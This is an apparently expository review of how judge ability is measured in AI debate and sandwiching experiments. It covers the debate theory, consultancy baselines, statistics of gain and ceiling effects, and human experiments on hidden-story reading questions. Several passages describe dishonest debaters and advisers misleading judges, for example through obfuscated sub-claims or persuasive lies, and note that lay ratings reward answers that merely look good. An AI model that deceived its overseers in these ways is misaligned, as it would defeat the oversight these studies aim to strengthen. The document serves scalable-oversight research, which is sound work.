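# Judge ability in debate and sandwiching experiments with human evaluators

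## Debate, sandwiching and the judge's task

Debate and sandwiching are two kinds of experiment in AI safety research. Both give people questions they cannot reliably answer alone, along with help from an AI system or human expert who knows more and may mislead them. In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know the answers check the result. The judge is the person (or, in some experiments, the model) who decides which answer is right after receiving help, and the protocol is the set of rules for giving that help. Researchers want to know how good a judge has to be for such help to work.

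### The grading problem

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. People score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how well a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person can only recognise a good performance. For still harder tasks, a person can neither produce an answer nor spot the flaws in one, because the flaws are too subtle or the work is too hard to follow.

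Ratings go wrong when the rater lacks the expertise to judge the answers. In *Writeup*, an account of their 2019 work at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive if it were trained on lay ratings.

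Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor accurately judge a stronger system's work. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 definition, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, about supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. A competent judge mainly lacks time under the first definition, whereas more time might not help under the second. The 2026 paper also found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, so knowledge about judges comes from theory and experiments.

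### The debate game

Irving and colleagues described debate as a game with five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater plays only to raise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" suggests telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". A developer would train a model by having it debate against itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. After training, the model can skip the debate and give the answer it would have opened with.

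Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater resigns, seeing no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure isn't enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before remembering the passport.

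The judge follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, which is a narrower task than weighing up two cases. The theory is that strong debaters will have picked the line that matters. A debater who abandons a point for a new one loses, since the objection to the old point stands. Refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, even if the opponent made several. Irving and colleagues worried that people would find this rule unnatural and keep believing an emotionally convincing argument after another argument from the same debater had been refuted.

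The proposal rests on one assumption, which they stated as a claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, a liar loses to a competent opponent, so both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. In their example, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to say "dog", explains the green as a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is none there. The liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, so the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't fit. The judge still has to recognize that it doesn't fit, so how hard it is to lie depends on who is judging.

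### How little the judge might have to do

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a computer program with a moderate running time (polynomial in the length of the question). Working alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If one powerful adviser gives it a solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a Sudoku. With two powerful debaters who alternate for many rounds and play optimally, it can answer any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the direct computation would take exponentially long.

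For example, suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2³⁰, which is a little over a billion. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a billion. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After thirty rounds the range has shrunk to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Until then the judge only has to add and subtract. If Alice's first answer was true, Bob has no winning reply.

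*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to ordinary work. One debater, the coder, submits a large change to a codebase, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The coder traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a library call. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in production differs from the documented one, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

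*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much the judge must read in a formal version of debate. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a single step as wrong. The judge reads the pointer, that step and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, this is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

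If people resembled the program in these proofs, ability would matter only up to a modest threshold. A judge would need to follow one small step and accept that it decides the matter. Above that threshold, the quality of the debaters would limit accuracy, so two judges of very different talent would end up equally accurate, and the weaker one, who started lower, would gain more. Irving and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the theory indicates a threshold exists, and that the question is whether humans are above it.

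They also called the complexity arguments "analogies only", and later theorists have worked on the places where the analogy is weakest. One is that the 2018 theorem allows the honest debater unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater wins with a realistic amount of work, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of judgements however long the computation is. These protocols require the debaters to be able to write out all the reasoning in a form that a patient human could check.

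A second weakness is obfuscation. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know that a false one exists. The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets the opponent assign probabilities to the sub-claims instead of locating the flaw. This protects against false arguments, but it also defeats correct ones whose conclusions would change if those probabilities shifted slightly. Obfuscation makes judges harder to measure because a debate can end in the wrong verdict even when the judge checked everything the debaters pointed to and made no mistake.

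The third weakness is that most of the proofs treat the judge as reliable on small steps, where people also make mistakes. The prime-counting debate involves about thirty additions and one primality test. If each check independently had a 1% chance of error, roughly 27 debates in 100 would contain at least one. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied such errors when the judge's verdicts are used as training feedback. They constructed problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge never errs, but *k* misjudged rounds force a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can settle down to the rate of bad feedback. These are worst cases, and real tasks may be easier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead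 makes the person the checker. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Theory supplies neither rate, so both have to be measured for each application.

### Why the assumption needed testing on people

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that whether debate leads to true answers depends on how people reason and what biases they have, and that we can learn this only by experiment.

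They described debate as an amplifier. Strong judges can follow arguments they could not have come up with, and can check them for consistency and against known facts. Even biased judges may do well if they are willing to adjust once an opponent exposes the bias. But judges with too much confirmation bias will accept misleading evidence and reject the explanation of why it misleads. The best debater is then a skilled liar, and debate makes matters worse. So they, too, expected a threshold of judge ability above which debate works and below which it fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, restates this idea.

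The two arguments for a threshold differ on what happens below it. The complexity result gives no guarantee there, whereas Irving and Askell feared that judges might do worse with help than without it. They also said the threshold model was "only intuition". The region between failure and success could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The second possibility is the bigger problem for ranking judges, since a person could be above the threshold for physics and below it for politics.

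Irving and Askell distinguished judging ability from knowledge. Expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but skill in evaluating arguments might. They drew an analogy to "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years, partly through methods that other people could learn. There may be "superjudges" as well. They asked how skilled people are at judging by default, whether good judges can be identified without already knowing the right answers, and whether training or teamwork makes people better judges.

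"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed using human debaters as stand-ins for language models, which could not yet hold a debate worth judging. Models can do so now, and many later experiments use them. The paper also listed what a usable task needs. The experimenters must know the true answer, while the judge must find the false one plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but neither should be able to write out a full proof within the debate's length limit. The judge must be able to check something, so a coin flip that the judge will never see is not a useful topic. The liar should also have no "tells", such as a tone of voice or a long pause, that an AI system would not show.

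Judges need to be tested against the best possible debaters, but human experts may have little practice at lying or may dislike doing it. When an honest debater wins because the opponent lies badly, the result overstates the judge's ability, and careful task design does not remove this problem.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a way of testing protocols such as debate. Cotra (2021) proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, starting from the example of health advice. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and could plausibly give better advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it imitated those strangers. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

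In a sandwiching experiment, the model knows more about a subject than one group of people and less than another. In medicine, the two groups are laypeople and doctors. The laypeople try to arrive at sound advice by questioning the model, comparing its answers, setting up a debate or using any other protocol, and the doctors then grade what they produced. The laypeople stand in for humanity in a future where AI systems know more than anyone, and the doctors provide a check that will not be available then. Cotra suggested the same arrangement for code, judged by people who cannot program, and for translation, judged by people who barely know one of the languages. Where a dataset already has reliable answers, an answer key can replace the experts, as it did for Bowman and colleagues.

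Experts must stay out of a sandwiching experiment until the end, because otherwise it would partly measure expert supervision. Replying to a commenter on the sandwiching post, Cotra agreed that experts must take no part in training and contribute no data to it. The same commenter doubted that the problem was new. For centuries, business owners who know what a contract should achieve but not the law have worked with lawyers who know the law but not what the owner wants, and an owner who also knows contract law still usually gets a better contract. Cotra granted that sandwiching might be hard to solve without new ideas, and hoped that attempts would lead to some.

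A further comment proposed an easier way to find non-experts: take people who could do the task and give them too little time, or hide some relevant facts. Irving and colleagues had made a similar suggestion for debate, using debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better. Both methods create a capability gap, which is how much better the debaters or adviser are at the task than the judge. But a protocol that helps a doctor who has only five minutes may do little for a layperson who has all day but lacks medical knowledge, and vice versa.

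### What to compare a protocol with

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little by itself, so experimenters also test the same questions under simpler conditions. The simplest is direct answering, in which the judge answers without help, giving a baseline for measuring any gain. When the experimenters have hidden a text from the judge, they can add a condition in which the judge reads the full text, to show how much better the judge could have done.

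In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe it as simulating a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the ratings do not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They also acknowledge that it is probably a weak baseline because the adviser is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. The adviser's side is therefore no evidence of which answer is correct, and a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

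In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it has chosen. This is closer to how people use AI models, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats a consultant who is not forced to argue falsely as the cleaner comparison for debate, because the consultancy's only handicap is then the lack of a critic. However, a judge can score well in open consultancy by agreeing with everything. If the adviser is right on 80 questions in 100 and the judge alone would get 60, the judge gains 20 points just by always agreeing. Kenton and colleagues therefore split the judge's accuracy by whether the adviser had chosen correctly. A judge who always agrees scores 100% when the adviser is right and 0% when the adviser is wrong.

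## How judge ability and the gain from help are measured

Experimenters usually measure a judge's ability by unaided accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly without help. This measure doesn't show why the judge got the other questions wrong, and a protocol may address some causes of error but not others.

### Five kinds of ability

"A more able judge" can mean one with better access to the evidence, more subject knowledge, better general reasoning, more care and time, or more resistance to bias. Judges might be asked, for instance, whether a certain patient may use ibuprofen for two weeks of back pain. The right answer is no, because the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the combination makes serious bleeding more likely. One debater argues for no and the other for yes. The judges in each pair below differ in one respect and are otherwise the same.

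- Access to the evidence: both judges are pharmacists, but only one may open the patient's file, which lists the warfarin.
- Subject knowledge: both have read the file, but only one knows that the two drugs interact.
- General reasoning: both know about the interaction. The debater arguing for yes cites a trial in which patients took both drugs for one day without harm. Only one judge notices that one day is weak evidence about two weeks.
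- Care and time: both would notice this, but the length of the trial is on the third page, and one judge has only two minutes.
- Resistance to bias: both have read the third page, but one has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble and can't quite believe that it is dangerous.

When a judge can't see the file, a debater can make up for this with one quotation from it, provided the judge can trust the quotation. It is harder to make up for knowledge the judge lacks, because the judge has to tell a true explanation of the interaction from a confident denial that the interaction exists.

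In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found several of these weaknesses when they examined the wrong verdicts of people who had judged arguments about short stories they could not read. Inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates, mistaken intuition to 5% and an invalid inference to 2%. In consultancies, trusting an adviser who had offered no plausible evidence contributed to 14%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) connects consultancy with automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's advice.

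Some experimental designs isolate one kind of ability. Kenton and colleagues used two versions of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one, the debaters had an article that explains the answer, and in the other nobody did. If the model judge can answer after reading the article but not before, it lacked the knowledge but not the reasoning to use it. Khan and colleagues took their stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose makers tested some readers without a time limit and gave others 45 seconds with the text. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every untimed reader answered correctly and fewer than half of the timed readers did.

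Researchers disagree about how much an information gap, created by hiding a text from the judge, can reveal about other gaps. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call it a poor proxy. They argue that people find it easier to spot a logical inconsistency than to make up for a complete lack of subject knowledge, and that a sophisticated enough lie can fool even a knowledgeable judge. Khan and colleagues preferred the information gap because a judge who already has all the information can ignore the debate and answer alone. They also listed as a limitation that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information.

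In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. For the experiments with model judges, they chose debaters that scored higher than the judges on general benchmarks. None of the experiments hid information from the judges. A gap in benchmark scores captures a broader difference between debater and judge than a hidden text does, but a benchmark score mixes several kinds of ability, so it can't show which of them a judge lacks. Carro and colleagues also call the measure limited.

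Being able to answer a question is also different from being able to check someone else's answer, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured both. In one pairing, the debater solved 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles alone and the judge solved 12.5%. The experimenters also measured how well the judge, and the critic who reviews the proposed answer, could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The gap between critic and judge on this task predicted whether debate would help, while the judge's raw capability did not. The experimenters treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings of models.

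Judges can agree and still be wrong, so agreement doesn't measure their ability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that clustered errors can raise reliability statistics. If ten pharmacists all learned from the same faulty textbook that ibuprofen is harmless, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. This is a problem for Irving and Askell's hope of finding good judges without knowing the right answers. Khan and colleagues tried something similar when they cut 30 recruits to 21 based on agreement and the quality of the judges' explanations, to avoid tuning the experiment on the answer key. That method selects consistent judges, but checking whether they are accurate still requires an answer key.

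### The judge and the capability gap

The capability gap depends on the debaters as well as the judge, so it can widen while the judge stays the same. Jiang and colleagues give each adviser a capability κᵢ and the judge a separate capability κ_J, and assume that the same increasing function *f* converts either into unaided accuracy. They define *q* as the probability that the judge picks the right answer after reading an exchange between two advisers who still disagree. They assume that *q* never falls as κ_J rises, and that it is one half when κ_J is zero, so a judge who knows nothing about a question also learns nothing from the arguments about it. They do not test this assumption, and it conflicts with the complexity theory behind debate, in which a judge who could never answer a question alone can still referee a debate about it.

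Khan and colleagues kept the same model judge and found that its accuracy rose when they strengthened the debaters and fell when they strengthened the adviser in consultancy. Assisted accuracy is therefore a property of the judge, debaters and protocol together, not of the judge alone.

Both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues measured debaters' strength with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by who beats whom. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates. Elo ratings can be calculated without an answer key, but they partly depend on the judge, who decides each winner. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, stronger model judges spread the same debaters over a wider range of ratings than weaker judges did. Two debaters that model judges had rated 139 points apart produced very similar results with human judges.

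### Measures of gain

Write *p*₀ for unaided accuracy and *p*₁ for assisted accuracy. Four measures are in use or easy to calculate:

- gain = *p*₁ − *p*₀
- errors removed = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)
- change in log-odds = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]
- gain over consultancy = assisted accuracy after debate − assisted accuracy after consultancy

The first three measures can rank the same two judges differently. For example, a weak judge might go from 55% to 75% and a strong judge from 80% to 92%.

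| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 55% | 80% |
| Assisted accuracy | 75% | 92% |
| Gain | 20 points | 12 points |
| Errors removed | 44% | 60% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.90 | 1.06 |

The weak judge gains more points, and the strong judge gains more on the other two measures. The right measure depends on the purpose. Points count the extra correct labels per hundred questions, so they suit a developer deciding which judges should get debates as an aid. Errors removed suits someone worried about the errors that remain. Log-odds come closest to measuring how much a judge learned. If an argument is three times as likely to appear when an answer is right as when it is wrong, it triples the odds on that answer whatever they were before, a shift of 1.10 in log-odds for every judge. A gain in log-odds is still only a rough measure of learning, because accuracy is an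 average over easy and hard questions.

The gain over consultancy is easy to misread. If a judge scores 70% alone, 55% after consultancy and 70% after debate, the gain is 15 points, even though the judge is no more accurate after debate than alone. Luck in the assignment of advisers can also distort the gain. When Khan and colleagues compared individual human judges, they gave equal weight to each person's accuracy with honest and with dishonest advisers, because random assignment could have given some people more honest advisers than others.

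In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to both usual baselines, the judge answering alone and consultancy. Under an information gap, a judge answering alone has seen less than one who has read a debate, and they consider consultancy too weak, as Kenton and colleagues do. They propose the agent score difference, ln *p*ᵀ − ln *p*ᶠ, where *p*ᵀ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an adviser has argued for it, and *p*ᶠ is the same for the false answer. A judge who believes honest advisers with probability 0.8 and lying ones with probability 0.6 scores 0.29, and one who believes every adviser completely scores zero. They designed the measure to compare protocols by how much they reward honesty, so it complements accuracy but doesn't replace it.

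*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1, which also penalises a judge who always agrees with the adviser. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with how often the judge gives it when it is the right one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If the adviser is right on 80 of 100 questions, a judge who always agrees scores 0.89 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.44.

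### A model with two sources of evidence

A small model makes it easier to see when weak judges should gain more. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a result from any debate experiment. Let *a* be the strength of the judge's own evidence about a two-option question, and *b* the strength of the evidence the judge takes from the protocol. Then

accuracy = Φ(√(*a*² + *b*²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. A judge without help has only *a*.

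The squares come from signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as the reading of a noisy signal. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, use the same rule to define ideal performance for a person working with an automated aid. The rule applies when the person's errors are independent of the aid's and the person weights each source by how good it is.

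The table compares the case where every judge gets the same evidence from the protocol (*b* = 1) with the case where weaker judges get less.

| *a* | Unaided accuracy | Gain if *b* = 1 for everyone | *b* if it rises with ability | Gain if *b* rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 34 points | 0 | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 18 points | 0.5 | 7 points |
| 1 | 84% | 8 points | 1 | 8 points |
| 1.5 | 93% | 3 points | 1 | 3 points |

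If every judge takes the same evidence, the weakest judge gains the most, including when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed (68% for the weakest judge, 47% for the strongest) or in log-odds. If *b* rises with ability, the weakest judge gains nothing and those in the middle gain the most. Jiang and colleagues assume that a judge with zero capability can only guess between the advisers, which corresponds to *b* = 0. The threshold that Irving and colleagues expected would appear as a sudden rise in *b* at some level of ability.

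The model can also be used to infer *b* from a judge's accuracy with and without the debate. In the earlier example, the weak judge's rise from 55% to 75% implies a *b* of about 0.66, and the strong judge's rise from 80% to 92% implies about 1.13. By this measure, the strong judge got much more out of the debate, even though their accuracy rose by 8 points less.

Experiments with automated aids suggest that *b* is neither ideal nor fixed. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance was closest to the two least efficient of seven models of how a person might combine the two judgements. A person who scores 75% alone would reach about 95% with the ideal combination, 93% by always following the aid, and 84% by flipping a coin whenever they disagreed with it. In *Leaving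 money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a similar task, and they fell furthest short of the ideal when the task was hardest and the aid most reliable. By analogy, weak judges may waste the most help even though they need it most. The analogy is loose because the experiment varied the difficulty of the task, not the ability of the person, and a diagnostic aid does not argue like a debater.

The model cannot represent help that lowers a judge's accuracy, because *b*² is never negative, but a judge who trusts a lying adviser may well do worse than alone. The rule also fails if the judge and the debaters make the same mistakes, because their evidence is then not independent.

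### Ceiling effects

A judge who scores 95% alone can gain at most 5 points, so on easy questions strong judges will seem to gain little however well the protocol works. The real ceiling may be below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes. Khan and colleagues allow for this with a measure called performance gap recovered, which divides the gain by the difference in accuracy between judges who have read the hidden text and judges who have not. Suppose a judge scores 50% alone, 70% after a debate and 90% with the text. The debate has removed 40% of the errors and recovered 50% of the gap.

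Physics teachers adopted the same formula as errors removed, under the name normalized gain, partly because dividing by the room left to improve seems to correct for ceilings. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) used test scores from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses to compare it with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores. They concluded that normalized gain is biased in favour of groups that start with high scores. They also cite an earlier study in which male students gained more than female students by normalized gain but not by any other measure. So if strong judges gain more only when gain is measured as errors removed, that is weak evidence that they learned more.

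Under this formula, if a protocol removes the same share of every judge's errors, weaker judges gain more points and close part of the gap, but they don't catch up. For example, if the protocol removes half of everyone's errors, two judges who start 20 points apart finish 10 points apart. Stroke researchers similarly model recovery as a share of the ability a patient has left to regain. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that this is equivalent to a straight-line relationship between starting and final scores. The slopes of the two descriptions always add up to 1.

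When a judge is right almost every time, luck on a single question can greatly change both the share of errors removed and the log-odds. A judge who gets 49 of 50 questions right alone and 48 after a debate has gone from one error to two, so the share of errors removed is minus 100%. That one answer lowers the log-odds by 0.71, while going from 25 to 26 right answers raises them by 0.08. The best protection is to use questions hard enough that even the strongest judge has plenty of room to improve.

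### Regression to the mean

Another error comes from sorting judges by their scores. Suppose 40 judges all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each answers ten questions alone. Luck spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so some score 40% and others 80%. If they then answer ten more questions, still without help, both groups will average about 60%. The low scorers will seem to have gained 20 points and the high scorers to have lost 20, though nobody's true accuracy has changed.

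Part of the problem is that the pre-test score enters the comparison twice, once as the measure of ability and once, subtracted, in the gain. This alone can produce a negative correlation between ability and gain. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) showed this in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a paper on brain stimulation. They gave 50 simulated people random, unrelated scores before and after a treatment that did nothing. The correlation between the starting score and the change was −0.67. When they split the group at the median, the lower half improved significantly and the upper half got significantly worse.

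The mistake has misled medical researchers. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported larger drops in pressure among patients who started with higher pressure, and the researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under a suitable analysis.

Lega and colleagues give a formula for the size of the bias from measurement error. If *k* is the share of the variation in pre-test scores that is due to error, then

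observed slope = true slope × (1 − *k*) − *k*.

The slope is the change in gain for each extra point on the pre-test. Suppose judges' true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each judge answers 20 questions before the debates. About half of the variation in their scores is then luck. Even if every judge gains the same amount, a judge who scored 10 points lower on the pre-test will seem to gain about 5 points more. With 200 questions each, this spurious difference shrinks to about 1 point. The problem is worst in small human studies and slight for model judges, which can answer hundreds of questions.

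Oldham's method corrects for this by comparing the gain with the average of the scores before and after, instead of with the score before. In effect, it tests whether the spread of scores has changed, so a ceiling that reduces the spread among strong judges can still make weak judges appear to gain more. Blomqvist's method corrects by reversing the formula above, but it needs an estimate of *k* from separate data. Lega and colleagues recommend trying more than one method, since none is perfect.

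Measuring ability on one set of questions and the gain on another is simpler, and it is essential when each person judges a single debate, as in the human experiments of Carro and colleagues. A score on one question is either 0% or 100%, so if they had sorted people by their first answer, only those who started out wrong could have improved, and only those who started out right could have got worse. They instead sorted people by a separate belief about the general topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, and then asked about a more specific claim before and after the debate. People with the false belief still tend to start lower on the specific claim, but this sorting does not select them for an unlucky guess on it.

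## Judges who cannot see the source text

Hiding the source text from judges avoids some of these measurement problems. People who have never seen a story can only guess at questions about it, so every judge starts near 50%, far below the ceiling, and experimenters don't need a noisy pre-test to sort them. In some of the best-known debate experiments with human judges, the judges are capable adults who count as "non-experts" only because they haven't read the text, a science fiction story of a few thousand words.

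### Hard questions about long stories

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a dataset of reading questions meant to be impossible to answer by skimming. They paid 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read texts of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 4,000 words) and write questions with four possible answers. They classed a question as hard if most of the readers given only 45 seconds with the text got it wrong, and 3,360 of the 6,737 questions in the final dataset were hard.

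When Pang and colleagues gave some of the QuALITY questions to new readers with unlimited time, the majority answer was right on 89% of the hard ones. These readers needed no special training. Workers estimated that reading one text and answering 20 questions about it took them 50 to 60 minutes. A judge who can't answer a hard question therefore mainly lacks the text or the time to read it.

Debate experiments keep the correct answer to each question and one tempting wrong one. In one story, a machine is flying a group of humans to its masters, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers arguing for the two answers both quoted the line in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The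 writer defending the wrong answer added that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters, and the other replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is true, but a judge who hasn't read the story can't confirm it from any single quotation, and can only notice that the opponent never quotes a line that mentions them.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY let judges see the story, but only briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. They recruited 194 judges on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each judge had 90 seconds with the story, in one of three conditions: the story alone, the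 story plus the quotations for both answers, or the story plus the quotations and the arguments.

On about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges answered these correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. The order was the same on the remaining questions. So the quotations helped a little, but adding the arguments didn't. In earlier trials, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, so lack of reading time probably doesn't explain the result. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments, either from the start or after being misled.

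One possible explanation was that neither writer had answered the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. All the judges could see the story and the quotations. They answered 74.8% of the questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. Judges could also abstain if unsure. When Parrish and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining, arguments still made no significant difference to how often the judges were right or wrong.

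Poorly written arguments don't seem to be the cause. The experimenters reread a sample and rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, both those for right answers and those for wrong ones. They also found that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

Even in the baseline, these judges had quotations selected by both sides, so the experiments tested only what the debaters' prose added. The judges could also search the story themselves, which gave them evidence that no debater controlled. Such a judge has less to learn from a debate than one who has never seen the text.

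### Human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story at all. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on the New York University debate team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations, which the software marked as verbatim. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer every round, and decided when to stop. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, which penalized confident mistakes, minus 0.05 for every extra round.

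Before the debaters had written anything, judges put the probability that an answer was correct between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Michael and colleagues did not separately test judges answering alone, but this is good evidence that the judges began with almost no idea which answer was right.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
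| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The 10-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is narrowly significant (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Judges in the debates scored about 8.5 points below that.

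A judge who said 50% at the outset and stopped would have scored −1. Judges of human debates did slightly better, averaging −0.89, but judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. These judges were right 74% to 80% of the time, but they would have scored higher by stopping at the outset with 50%, because they lost more points for the rounds they used and their confident mistakes than they gained.

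Judges working with human consultants had the most trouble with dishonest ones, who deceived them 40% of the time. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. This may be because judges could be sure of the answer once they caught it in a clumsy lie, while an honest consultant always left them some doubt. GPT-4 also debated poorly, using less than half as many quotations per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

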